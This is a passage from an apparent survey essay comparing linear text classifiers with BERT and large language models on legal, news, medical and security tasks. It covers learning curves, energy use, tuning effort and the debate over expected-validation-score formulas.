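On SCOTUS, pretraining on legal text made a bigger difference than using the whole document. CaseLaw-BERT has the same number of weights as ordinary BERT but was pretrained on US case law. In the published results, it scored 8.3 points higher than ordinary BERT on SCOTUS but 1.4 points lower on ECtHR (A).

The SVM's lead over the legally pretrained models is also much less secure than its lead over BERT. Clavié and Alphonsus ran their own SVMs on SCOTUS and got 74.4, below both legal models (76.2 and 76.4 in the version of the benchmark they used) but above BERT's 70.5. A BERT variant came first on all six tasks in their results. CaseLaw-BERT would also overtake the SVM if extra validation texts improved its score as much as they improved BERT's, but Lin and colleagues did not report that run.

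Across Clavié and Alphonsus's legal tasks, the best BERT model made on average 18% fewer errors than the SVM, compared with 85% fewer on four general collections of news, reviews and encyclopedia entries. They were struck by how small the legal gains were and offer three possible explanations: the tasks may be too easy or their language too ordinary, classifying texts may not require BERT's strengths, or BERT may fail to capture combinations of legal concepts.

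The contrast they wanted to explain comes partly from weak baselines. They took the general SVM scores from a study of classifiers for small datasets, in which the best SVM scored 80.7% on IMDB film reviews. BERT, at 95.6%, makes 77% fewer errors than that SVM, but only about 50% fewer than NBSVM, which had reached 91.22% in 2012. Word counts may still work unusually well on legal text, but the difference is far smaller than it looked.

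Keeping the same classifier and changing only the features is a cleaner way to measure the value of pretraining. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) does this with a linear SVM that classifies passages of court opinions by their role in the argument. The SVM's macro-F1 was 0.69 on five roles and 0.78 on four with TF-IDF features, and 0.71 and 0.80 with vectors from Legal-BERT. The TF-IDF features were better for identifying procedural history (0.82 against 0.79), which judges tend to recount in stock phrases.

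With few labels, the same swap can help far more. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) trained logistic regression to sort public comments on where Germany should store its nuclear waste into 14 categories. They trained it on 189 comments and tested it on another 189, repeating this with ten different splits. Its accuracy was 0.41 with TF-IDF weights for runs of two and three characters, and 0.57 with vectors from a pretrained sentence model. The best of the 11 language models they prompted without examples, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 0.51.

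That result favours a linear classifier but not engineered features, which did worse than several of the language models. The task was also unusually hard for the language models because the prompt listed the categories without explaining them, and no one could reliably sort comments into "geoWK" and "application of geoWK" without seeing examples.

Newer models have been tested on simplified versions of the LexGLUE tasks. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reports 90.0% accuracy on SCOTUS for a 14-billion-parameter legal model given no labelled examples, but warns that its figures are not comparable with the LexGLUE scores. Its version of the task was much easier than choosing among all the issue areas. Memorisation is another concern, as the title of *Large-Language Memorization During the Classification of United States Supreme Court Cases* (2025) suggests. Supreme Court opinions are public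 and widely discussed, so a language model's pretraining data may already include text about the cases it is asked to classify.

### How many labels it takes to match a prompted model

A language model that needs no labels has an advantage over a linear classifier when no texts are labelled. Someone with unlabelled texts would find it useful to know how many they would have to label for the linear classifier to perform as well.

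Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, plotted learning curves for Complement Naive Bayes with TF-IDF weights for words and word pairs. This classifier is Rennie and colleagues' corrected version of Naive Bayes, and is still linear. They trained on about 10,000 labelled texts in each of three collections: Amazon reviews (positive or negative), AG News (four topics) and 20 Newsgroups (20 topics, with headers and footers removed to make the task harder). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

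| Model | Amazon | AG News | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement Naive Bayes | 88.2 | 89.1 | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression | 88.7 | 88.4 | 67.3 |
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), fine-tuned | 93.5 | 90.6 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 97.2 | 93.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, zero-shot | 97.8 | 89.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, five examples in the prompt | 98.0 | 88.4 | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, zero-shot | 97.4 | 83.2 | 69.2 |
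| Qwen3.5 397B, zero-shot | 98.0 | 84.8 | 66.4 |

Naive Bayes matched the zero-shot Qwen3.6-27B with around 10,000 labels on 20 Newsgroups and nearly matched it with the same number on AG News. On Amazon reviews it never came close. The comparison was similar with larger models. On AG News, GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters) scored 88.2 and Kimi-K2 (one trillion) scored 87.0.

The figure of 10,000 labels is less precise than it sounds. Sada and colleagues note that the Naive Bayes curves flatten well before that point, so a small change in either a curve or the language model's score can move the crossing by thousands of labels or remove it. If the language model scored two points higher, Naive Bayes might never catch up, however many labels it had.

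The tie on AG News is also doubtful. To save money, the researchers ran the language models on only 500 of the 2,000 test texts. In another experiment in the same paper, apparently on those 500, Naive Bayes scored 85.6% and the language model 88.8%. Their significance test gave p = 0.07 for the comparison, which seems too low for a difference of 0.1 points but about right for a difference of three.

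The language models' advantage on Amazon reviews may instead come from pretraining on those reviews. The collection has been public for years, so many of the reviews, with their star ratings, were probably in the pretraining data. On another sentiment task that was less likely to be in that data, Naive Bayes beat the zero-shot model by 81.7 to 73.0. The two collections may differ in other ways, so this one comparison does not show how much of the Amazon score comes from memorization, but it is a good reason not to treat 98% as typical of sentiment tasks.

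AG News has become a standard test, so several studies can be compared on it. Zschache and Hartwig used 200 labelled texts, and Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) used 400 in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*.

| Study | Labels | Logistic regression on word features | Best zero-shot model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zschache and Hartwig | 200 | 65 | 88 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
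| Butler and colleagues | 400 | 80.0 | 89.7 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Sada and colleagues | 10,000 | 88.4 | 89.0 (Qwen3.6-27B) |

The linear column rises steeply at first and then more slowly, although the three studies also differ in their features and settings. The zero-shot column hardly changes, despite large differences in the age and size of the models. Fine-tuned models do better, with 93.3 for Qwen3-8B and 95.2 for BERT in the results that Clavié and Alphonsus cite. The zero-shot models therefore seem to lack something that can be learned from labels, probably how the people who sorted the stories chose between categories. For example, a report on a technology company's profits could go under business or under science and technology, and a model can't tell from general knowledge which one they chose.

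If that is right, a linear classifier catches up with prompting on such tasks partly because it learns those habits too. Stronger models would then not necessarily raise zero-shot scores much on AG News, though they might on tasks where the difficulty lies in the text.

### Examples in the prompt

Putting a few labelled examples in the prompt (few-shot use) might give the benefit of labels with little labelling. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, tested this on 15 collections of medical abstracts. For each collection, a program had to judge whether articles belonged in a systematic review of a class of drugs. Relevant articles were scarce, so they measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all cut-offs. A higher figure means that relevant articles rank nearer the top.

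| Model | Average over 15 collections |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.499 |
| Random forest, tuned | 0.556 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.474 |
| SciDeBERTa-v2, fine-tuned | 0.531 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three examples | 0.495 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three examples | 0.485 |
| Gemma 2 9B, three examples | 0.469 |
| Mistral 7B, three examples | 0.456 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, three examples | 0.439 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, three examples | 0.335 |

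The winner, a random forest, averages many decision trees and is not linear. Naive Bayes is linear, and on average it was level with the best prompted model. It was ahead of Llama 3.1 8B on nine collections and behind on six. Differences on individual collections were sometimes large. On opioids, Naive Bayes scored 0.095 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.301, while on calcium channel blockers Naive Bayes scored 0.569 to Llama's 0.486.

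The language models used more labelled data than the three examples in each prompt suggest. For every abstract, the program searched the whole training set for the three most similar labelled abstracts and put those in the prompt. Over a full test, it drew on about 80% of the training set. With three random examples, the four open models averaged 0.357, no better than the 0.363 they got with none. The gain therefore came from retrieving similar examples, which needs a large labelled collection, as Naive Bayes does. Proboszcz and Cichosz did not test small collections, so their results don't show how many labels either method needs.

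None of the studies above tested the strongest models of late 2026. The newest in the learning-curve study are GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-27B, and the biomedical study uses models from 2024 and 2025. This is typical. For example, *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) compares TF-IDF classifiers with GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, all small or superseded, and prompts the language models with label names and examples but no definitions. The scores show what an organisation might get from a cheap model and a short prompt, but they are poor evidence about the best that prompting can do.

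### When both sides train on the same labels

Fine-tuning removes the language model's main disadvantage and usually puts it ahead of linear classifiers. In the learning-curve study, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B beat Naive Bayes by 9.0 points on Amazon reviews, 4.2 on AG News and 5.1 on 20 Newsgroups. DistilBERT, which is over a hundred times smaller, needed only about 250 labels to pass Naive Bayes on Amazon reviews and AG News, but stayed behind it at every training size on 20 Newsgroups.

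Neural networks' lead can be modest even with a lot of data. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) predicts the severity and weakness type of software security flaws from short descriptions. On 36,325 flaws from 2024, a fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, got 69.9% of the severity levels right, compared with 67.1% for logistic regression on TF-IDF features. For weakness type, the scores were 70.9% and 67.2%.

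Part of the second gap comes from the linear model's setup. It could choose only among the 100 most common types, so it could not get any of the 3,023 flaws of rarer types right. The fine-tuned model got 7% of those right, which accounts for about 0.6 of the 3.7 points. Elsewhere, its largest gains were on questions that depend less on keywords, such as what access an attacker needs. Both models were almost perfect on weaknesses that descriptions usually name, such as SQL injection.

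Without fine-tuning, Phi-3.5-mini predicted the correct severity level for only 20.8% of a sample of 2,000 flaws. Official rules compute severity from eight properties of a flaw, and when Dixit and colleagues applied those rules to the model's predictions of those properties, accuracy rose to 43.5%. The predicted properties evidently contained more information about severity than the model's direct answers did, but logistic regression was still more accurate, at 65.3% on the same sample.

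A much smaller pretrained model can do about as well as a large one. On the bug reports from Kanatov and colleagues, CodeBERT, with about 125 million parameters, had a macro-F1 of 0.518, which is within the margin of error of the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B's 0.526. The best TF-IDF classifier scored lower, but it trained on 12,800 reports while Llama trained on 16,000. The imbalance was the other way round in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

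At least one recent comparison favours linear classifiers. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compares a fine-tuned encoder called Laya with logistic regression on TF-IDF features, using 1,008 test items from six tasks. The linear classifiers got 89.9% right and Laya 84.2%, a gap too large to be chance. However, each task had its own linear classifier, and handling one task is easier than handling several with a single model.

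### When the texts change

All of these scores depend on the test texts resembling the training texts. In use, the texts often change, and people commonly expect pretrained models to handle the change better because pretraining has exposed them to words and phrasings that the labelled data lacks.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, fine-tuned HerBERT, a Polish model with 124 million parameters, to detect hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, and compared it with logistic regression on word and character n-grams. They trained mostly on statements, then tested both models on *Gadzi Język*, a set of 520 prompts that instruct a chatbot to do something harmful, such as "Write how to...".

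| Model | Macro-F1, familiar texts | Macro-F1, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, n-grams | 0.868 | 0.462 |
| Complement Naive Bayes, n-grams | 0.717 | 0.393 |
| HerBERT, fine-tuned | 0.911 | 0.496 |

Both models lost about 0.41. HerBERT stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 0.043 to 0.034. Górski and colleagues describe generalising to new kinds of text as the pretrained model's real value, though they concede that its advantage there is modest. Their figures give little support to the claim about generalising. They also chose their HerBERT model partly by its results on these prompts, which favours it in the comparison.

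The thresholds mattered more than the model. HerBERT scored 0.699 on 348 of the new prompts after its probabilities were rescaled and its thresholds reset on the other 172. But nearly all the prompts are harmful, and the thresholds set on them flagged every safe text as crime, which made that version unusable. Logistic regression wasn't adjusted this way, so it is unclear how far its score would have recovered.

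The test is also small and unbalanced. Only four prompts count as vulgar, yet that category makes up a fifth of the macro-F1. Micro-F1 is a worse measure because 97% of the prompts are about crime. A program that always answered "crime" would have a micro-F1 of 0.910 on the researchers' test split, above HerBERT's 0.778 and logistic regression's 0.642.

Scores on familiar texts did not predict robustness, even among versions of the same network. Two standard changes to HerBERT's training raised its macro-F1 on familiar texts from 0.9111 to 0.9136 and 0.9138, but lowered it on the harmful prompts from 0.699 to 0.656 and 0.606.

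The descriptions of security flaws are an example of milder change. Dixit and colleagues trained on descriptions from 2022 and 2023 and tested on those from 2024, partly because near-copies of a description often appear weeks apart and a random split would put them in both the training and test sets. The linear model scored within five points of the fine-tuned model on every measure of accuracy.

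### Speed and energy

A linear classifier takes so much less computing time that it can be the sensible choice even when it scores a few points lower. On SCOTUS, the SVM trained in 71 seconds on an ordinary processor, and choosing thresholds brought the total to just over two minutes. One BERT run with default settings took 40 minutes on a graphics card, and searching for better settings took 3 hours 21 minutes. Lin and colleagues describe the linear methods as hundreds of times faster, but that figure compares the SVM with the whole search. Compared with a single BERT run, the SVM was about 34 times faster on SCOTUS, about 100 times faster on EUR-LEX, and more than 1,000 times faster on the two tasks with the shortest texts.

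Running a trained model takes little computation per text, but the total adds up over millions of texts. Sada and colleagues measured Naive Bayes at 7,979 texts a second on one machine and a small language model, OLMo-2-1B, at 200. On a second machine, with a faster processor and an older graphics card, the figures were 21,587 and 44. Naive Bayes was 40 times as fast on the first machine and 486 times as fast on the second. The language models in their accuracy tests were at least 18 times larger than OLMo and took 9 to 32 seconds per text, including reasoning time.

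They estimate 0.02 joules per text for Naive Bayes and measured 1.70 for OLMo. For ten million texts, that is roughly 0.06 and 5 kilowatt-hours, a large ratio but not much electricity in either case. Larger models can use much more. In Zschache and Hartwig's tests on the nuclear waste comments, Qwen 2.5 72B used 48.7 watt-hours for 189 comments, which would come to about 2,600 kilowatt-hours for ten million.

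| Model | Accuracy | Watt-hours for 189 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 0.41 | under 0.01 |
| Logistic regression, sentence vectors | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 5.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 48.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.51 | 48.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.46 | 702.06 |

The last model writes out its reasoning before answering. This used 14 times as much energy as the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B and did not improve accuracy. On four other collections, again with 200 labels, at least one language model used more energy than the linear classifiers but beat them all, by as much as 0.25 on Yelp reviews.

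A system can also use both. Sada and colleagues used Naive Bayes to classify every text and sent only the low-confidence cases to a language model. On Amazon reviews, sending 43% of the texts gave 97.2% accuracy, close to the language model's 97.8% alone. On AG News, sending 24% gave 89.6%, better than either model alone, but the gain over the language model was only about four texts in 500. They seem to have chosen that setting after seeing the results, so the gain may not hold up on new texts.

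### Letting a language model write the features

Engineered features take human effort, but a language model can do some of the work of designing them. Butler and colleagues built a system in which Claude Haiku 4.5 looks at labelled examples and proposes ten yes-or-no questions about a text. For news stories, one question was whether the text contains sports terms such as athletes' names. The same model then answers the ten questions for every text, and logistic regression learns a weight for each answer.

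The system improves the questions over 15 rounds. After each round, the language model receives a list of misclassified texts, how often each question gets a "yes" in each class, and how much accuracy drops without that question. The model keeps the most useful questions and replaces the weak ones, and the system keeps the new set only if it does better in cross-validation. For emotions in online comments, the model replaced a question about exclamation marks, which people use in many moods, with one about concrete threats, which suggest anger.

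The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three splits of the data.

| Task | TF-IDF | First set of questions | Improved questions | Claude Haiku 4.5, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Emotions (seven classes) | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Credit risk (two classes) | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

Ten questions beat thousands of TF-IDF features on all three tasks, an impressive result with only about 400 training texts. The lead could shrink with more labels, since TF-IDF reached 88.4 on AG News with 10,000. The comparison with direct prompting is less clear. On emotions, the difference of 2.3 points is smaller than the variation between splits. The large win on credit risk involves tables of financial figures written out as text, so it is weak evidence about language tasks. On that task, Claude Haiku 4.5 by itself labelled about four in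 five applicants as risky, and its accuracy was no better than chance.

Like linear classifiers, the hybrid lets a person read every feature and its weight, which is valuable when a bank must explain why it refused a loan. But it needs more computation than they do. The search took about 5,000 calls to the language model, and classifying each new text takes one more, the same as asking the model for the answer directly.

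## Tuning effort on each side

Before training a model, researchers choose its hyperparameters, such as C in an SVM, the length of the n-grams, or a network's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They usually train the model several times with different settings and keep the version that scores best on a validation set. A researcher who tries 50 settings for a new model and only one for the baseline will probably find that the new model scores higher, even if the two are equally good.

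### Ten minutes of tuning against fourteen hours of training

In 2016, Bowen Xu and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognise related threads on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The network sorted pairs of threads into four classes: duplicates, direct links (one thread helps to answer the other's question), indirect links (one has useful related information) and unrelated threads. Its overall F1 was 0.841, compared with 0.656 for an SVM. *Easy over Hard* (Fu and Menzies, 2017) used the same labelled pairs but searched harder for good SVM settings.

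They used differential evolution, which improves a population of settings at once, to tune C, the kernel type, and two numbers that shape the kernel.

1. The program draws 40 random combinations of settings, trains an SVM with each on 5,760 pairs of threads, and measures its F1 on another 640.
2. For each combination, it picks three others, a, b and c, and builds a challenger from them. In the standard version of the method, a numerical setting becomes a + f·(b − c), where f is a fixed factor. If C is 20 in a, 30 in b and 10 in c, and f is 0.5, the challenger's C is 30. Some settings keep their value from a.
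3. The program trains an SVM with the challenger's settings, which replace the old combination if they give a higher F1.
4. It goes through the population again and again until no challenger wins, then returns the best combination.

At first b and c tend to be far apart, so the search makes large jumps. As the population gathers around good values, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. Xu and colleagues had used a grid search, which tries values at fixed intervals and can miss good ones in between. The grid search seems to have gained them almost nothing, since Fu and Menzies's own untuned SVM scored 0.650.

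The table shows F1 on 1,600 test pairs.

| Class | Xu's SVM | Xu's network | Tuned SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 0.663 | 0.898 | 0.878 |
| Direct link | 0.488 | 0.824 | 0.841 |
| Indirect link | 0.873 | 0.805 | 0.969 |
| Unrelated | 0.600 | 0.849 | 0.909 |
| Overall | 0.656 | 0.841 | 0.899 |

About three quarters of the tuned SVM's lead comes from indirect links, where even Xu's SVM had beaten the network. The network still did better on duplicates.

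This result is not a win for a linear classifier with engineered features, although people could easily cite it as one. Xu's SVM had a radial basis function kernel. Fu and Menzies searched over that kernel, a linear one and two others, but never report which one their tuned SVM used. The features were learned rather than engineered. A program had learned word vectors from 100,000 Stack Overflow texts about Java, and each thread's features were the sum of its words' vectors.

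The tuned SVM took 10 minutes, including the search, while Xu and colleagues reported 14 hours to train their network, 84 times as long. The computers don't explain the gap, since Fu and Menzies used a 2.7 GHz Intel i5 with 8 GB of memory and Xu and colleagues used a 2.5 GHz i7 with 16 GB. But the exact ratio means little, because a graphics card would probably have trained the network much faster and the 10 minutes do not seem to include learning the word vectors. Fu and Menzies also averaged their scores over ten runs without making clear whether the 10 minutes covered one run or all of them. If it covered only one, all ten would still have taken about an eighth of the network's time.

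A more serious problem is that Fu and Menzies tuned only the SVM, using at least 80 trials. They copied the network's scores from the earlier paper, so they could not test whether the differences were larger than chance, and nobody knows how much a similar search would have improved the network. Their results show that Xu and colleagues had underestimated the SVM by about 0.24, but not that the SVM beats an equally well-tuned network. Fu and Menzies claim only that the SVM is at least comparable.

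### Letting a program choose the n-grams

Yogatama and Smith (2015), in *Bayesian Optimization of Text Representations*, offer better evidence about linear classifiers. They tuned logistic regression on n-grams, searching over the features as well as the classifier's settings. The search chose the shortest and longest n-grams (one to three words), whether to use raw counts, TF-IDF or just presence, whether to drop very common words, and which of two penalties to put on the weights. These choices give 72 combinations. The search also set the strength of the penalty and the tolerance for stopping training, each of which can take any value in a range.

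They tried only 30 combinations of settings for each dataset and used Bayesian optimisation to choose them. After each trial, the program divides the past trials into a better and a worse group and estimates how common each setting is in each group. It then tries settings that are much more common in the better group. For example, if most of the better trials used word pairs and few of the worse ones did, the next trial will probably use word pairs.

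The table compares the test accuracy of the tuned classifier with the best earlier results that Yogatama and Smith list.

| Dataset | Earlier linear classifier | Tuned logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (Stanford) | 81.8 | 82.4 | 87.8 |
| Amazon electronics reviews | 90.7 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 90.6 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.8 | 87.8 | 76.2 |

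The tuned linear model beat every earlier linear result in the table and several networks of the time, but not the best networks for sentiment. Its lead on 20 Newsgroups is large, but the network it beat there dates from 2008. On IMDB, NBSVM had reached 91.2 three years earlier, slightly better than the tuned model, by weighting the features well. Yogatama and Smith left NBSVM out because they count it as an ensemble of two methods.

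The best settings varied in ways people would be unlikely to guess. For speeches in the US Congress, the search selected word pairs without single words. On seven of the eight tasks, it selected presence over counts or TF-IDF. Researchers who had earlier built SVMs for the Amazon reviews compared several weightings, but not presence. Some of the apparent weakness of linear classifiers may therefore be due to researchers not trying certain weightings.

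### Networks that nobody tuned properly

A careless hyperparameter search can hurt neural networks just as much. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* collects scores that different papers report for the same BERT model on the same datasets. The highest and lowest scores on a given dataset differ by up to 13 points. The survey lists them alongside results from its own linear SVM, which used single words with TF-IDF weights and the default C of 1.

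| Dataset | Linear SVM | Lowest BERT score | Highest BERT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 83.4 | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| Reuters news, 8 topics | 97.5 | 96.8 | 98.2 |
| Reuters news, 52 topics | 94.7 | 91.4 | 97.1 |
| Medical abstracts (Ohsumed) | 67.4 | 60.5 | 73.5 |
| Film-review sentences | 76.4 | 76.1 | 86.9 |

On all five datasets, an untuned SVM beats the lowest BERT scores in the literature and loses to the highest, so a comparison could report either method as the winner depending on which scores it used.

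One paper accounts for four of the five lowest scores. It does not give its learning rate, which the survey suggests may have been too high. In the survey's own runs, lowering the rate from 0.00005 to 0.000035 raised BERT's accuracy on the medical abstracts from 71.5% to 73.5%. But a high learning rate can't be the only cause of the low scores, since another group also used 0.00005 but got only 65.7%. Some groups also prepared the texts differently.

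The SVM in the table could probably do better too. Yogatama and Smith's tuned logistic regression had scored 87.8 on the same split of 20 Newsgroups, slightly above the highest BERT score, though differences in how the two groups prepared the posts may have contributed to the gap.

Raval, Pandit and Upadhyay (2026) conclude in *LLM is Not All You Need* that classical models remain the most dependable option for many medical classification tasks, but their study also contains evidence against its own comparison. In one task, models had to predict diabetes from eight measurements per patient, which the researchers wrote out as text for the language models. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, for one epoch, or a single pass through the training data, and later tried training it for longer.

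| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Ranking of patients (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.3% | 0.627 | 0.836 |
| Gemma, 1 epoch | 66.6% | 0.089 | 0.519 |
| Gemma, 5 epochs | 81.4% | 0.705 | 0.774 |
| Gemma, 10 epochs | 83.5% | 0.715 | 0.799 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 99.8% | 0.997 | 0.999 |

Gemma identified almost none of the patients with diabetes after one epoch, but after five it beat logistic regression on accuracy and F1. Logistic regression was still better at ranking patients by risk (last column, where 0.5 is chance). The paper's main comparison uses the one-epoch model. Given the five-epoch results, the claim that classical models are far superior on this task depends entirely on LightGBM, which is not linear.

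LightGBM's score is also suspiciously high for a prediction from eight measurements. Raval and colleagues mention that information may have leaked from the test data into the training data. If the same patients appear in both, Gemma may have improved with longer training partly because it memorised them. Since the measurements came from a table of numbers, the experiment provides little evidence about language tasks.

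Poor tuning can also mislead a whole line of research. An influential paper on assigning medical codes to texts tuned its model properly on the full set of codes, then reused the same settings for a smaller set of frequent codes. The smaller set became a popular benchmark, and later papers reported one improvement after another. *Parameter Selection* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that most of these newer methods do not beat the original one when it is tuned for the smaller set. Researchers run a similar risk with a linear baseline when they copy its settings, or just its score, from an earlier paper.

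Chih-Jen Lin, a co-author of that study and a developer of LIBLINEAR, also helped re-test XML-CNN, an influential convolutional network for texts with several labels. In *Even the Simplest Baseline Needs Careful Re-investigation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the network and got results that contradicted some of the original claims. They attribute its reported superiority mainly to "unbelievable coincidences".

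### The expected best score after n trials

A single best score doesn't show how many trials it took to find. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes reporting the expected best validation score after one trial, two trials and so on. Researchers can calculate this from trials they have already run, provided they chose the settings at random.

Suppose a researcher has run B trials and sorted their scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_B. Now imagine drawing n of these scores at random, with repeats allowed. The chance that all n are no higher than the i-th lowest score is (i/B)ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that they are all no higher than the score below it leaves the chance that the i-th lowest is the best of the n. The expected best score is therefore

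E(n) = Σ vᵢ · [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

Suppose four trials of a network give scores of 60, 70, 72 and 80, and four trials of a linear classifier give 72, 72, 73 and 73.

| n | Weights, lowest to highest score | Network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 70.5 | 72.5 |
| 2 | 1/16, 3/16, 5/16, 7/16 | 74.4 | 72.75 |
| 4 | 1/256, 15/256, 65/256, 175/256 | 77.3 | 72.9 |

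For n = 2, the network's score is (60 + 3·70 + 5·72 + 7·80)/16 = 74.4. The linear classifier is therefore the better choice when there is time for only one trial, and the network is better when there is time for two. A paper that reported only the best scores, 80 and 73, would not show that the choice depends on the number of trials.

Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They ran 50 trials each of logistic regression on n-grams and a convolutional network to sort film-review sentences into five grades, from very negative to very positive. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the network was ahead after that. The best validation accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. That is a difference of only about 8 of the 1,101 validation sentences, so the network's lead is not very secure either.

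Dodge and colleagues also used the method to estimate how much tuning earlier papers had done. SciTail is a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the paper that introduced it compared a new neural model with several baselines. Dodge and colleagues expected to need about 20 trials to match the new model's published score, but only two to match the score of the baseline that counted shared n-grams. The SciTail team had apparently stopped tuning that baseline early. These figures depend on the range of settings that Dodge and colleagues searched, since the SciTail paper didn't report the range it used. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference, only 10% reported the number of tuning trials.

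### A dispute about the formula

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula gives scores that are too low on average whenever n is more than 1 and the scores vary, because it allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. In the example, the best of the network's four trials scored 80, but four draws with repeats will often miss that trial, so the formula gives 77.3.

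Their corrected formula averages the best score over every possible set of n different trials. For n = 2 it gives 75.7 for the network and 72.8 for the linear classifier, so the original formula's estimates were 1.3 points too low for the network and only 0.1 too low for the linear classifier. The error grows with the spread of the scores, so it disadvantages models that are sensitive to their settings, usually the neural network in comparisons like these.

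This can change which model comes out ahead. Tang and colleagues used real tuning results to simulate trials of a simple feed-forward network and a recurrent network on Reuters news stories. The recurrent network was harder to tune but better after enough trials. With 25 trials of each, the original formula on average put the simple network ahead for budgets of 20 to 25 trials, even though the recurrent one was better. They also tested a common way of adding margins of error to these scores. By n = 20, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time.

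Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accept that their formula is biased but still recommend it over a corrected version. The corrected version is right on average, but its results vary more from one set of trials to the next. In their simulations, the original formula came closer to the true value overall.

They also tested how often each formula leads to the wrong choice of model. They ran 100 trials each of a convolutional network and a linear classifier on word vectors, and the network was better at every budget. Then they repeatedly drew 15 to 30 of the trials at random and used each formula to estimate the best score for a budget of that size. The corrected formula wrongly favoured the linear classifier more often than the original did. This criticism also applies to most papers, which report the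 best score found, because the corrected formula returns that score when n equals the number of trials.

Both sides have a point, since bias caused the problem in one experiment and random variation caused it in the other. Researchers can largely avoid choosing between the formulas by running many more trials than the budget in question, as the formulas gave very similar curves with 100 trials.

### What counts as an equal budget

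The value of a tuning trial depends on the range of settings it is drawn from, so giving two models the same number of trials may not be a fair comparison. For the five-grade sentiment task, Dodge and colleagues took the ranges for logistic regression from Yogatama and Smith, and those for the network from another group's study of which settings matter. The count of 50 trials leaves out this earlier work, which helped both models. No such work exists for a newer kind of model, so more of its trials will go to poor settings.

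Equal computing time favours linear classifiers much more than an equal number of trials does. One trial of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, and one trial of the network took 39 seconds on a graphics card, so all 50 trials of logistic regression took as long as two trials of the network. With equal numbers of trials, the network overtook logistic regression after about 10. But it needed 16 trials, or more than ten minutes, to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%, which was still below the best that logistic regression had found in 78 seconds.

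Computing time is the more useful measure for someone who has to pay for it, but it depends on the hardware and on how efficient the software is. It also leaves out pretraining. A user who fine-tunes BERT for 40 minutes benefits from a much longer computation that someone else has already run.

Human effort is the hardest to count. Dodge and colleagues estimated that matching the published score of BiDAF, a neural model for answering questions about a text, would take 55 random trials and 18 days on a graphics card. They suspected that the model's developers reached that score through experience and extensive tuning by hand, neither of which the BiDAF paper reported.

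Designing features is tuning of this kind. When a designer studies a classifier's errors, adds a feature and keeps it if the validation score rises, that is a trial, even if nobody records it. Niculae and colleagues spent little effort on their argument-mining features because they copied nearly all of them, but the original designers had to work them out. If a count of tuning effort includes the network's 50 learning rates but not the features that people tried and rejected, it understates the effort that went into the linear classifier. Yogatama and Smith's search is easier to compare with a network's because a program made most of the choices about features, in 30 recorded trials.

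Dodge and colleagues doubt there is a simple way to make such comparisons fair, but they offer a useful rule for unequal budgets. If the model with the smaller budget wins, the result stands, because more tuning would only have helped it, whereas a win for the model with the larger budget may be due to the model, the budget or both. This reasoning holds only if more tuning never hurts, but it can hurt performance on new texts. Liu and Wang (2021) found that automatic tuning of pretrained language models sometimes still overfitted, even with more suitable search ranges and more time.

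Applying the rule also requires choosing whether to compare computing time or the number of tuning trials. In Fu and Menzies's experiment, the SVM used far less computing time than the network, so its win is valid by that measure. But the SVM may well have had more trials, in which case the win could be due to the tuning.

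## When a simple classifier's success exposes a flaw in the dataset

Even a comparison between two well-tuned models can mislead if the dataset is flawed. Suppose a test asks whether a second sentence follows from a first, and a classifier gets most of the answers right without seeing the first. It can't have compared the two sentences, so it must be using clues in the second. A neural network trained on the full items could use the same clues, so a high score would not show that it can compare sentences.

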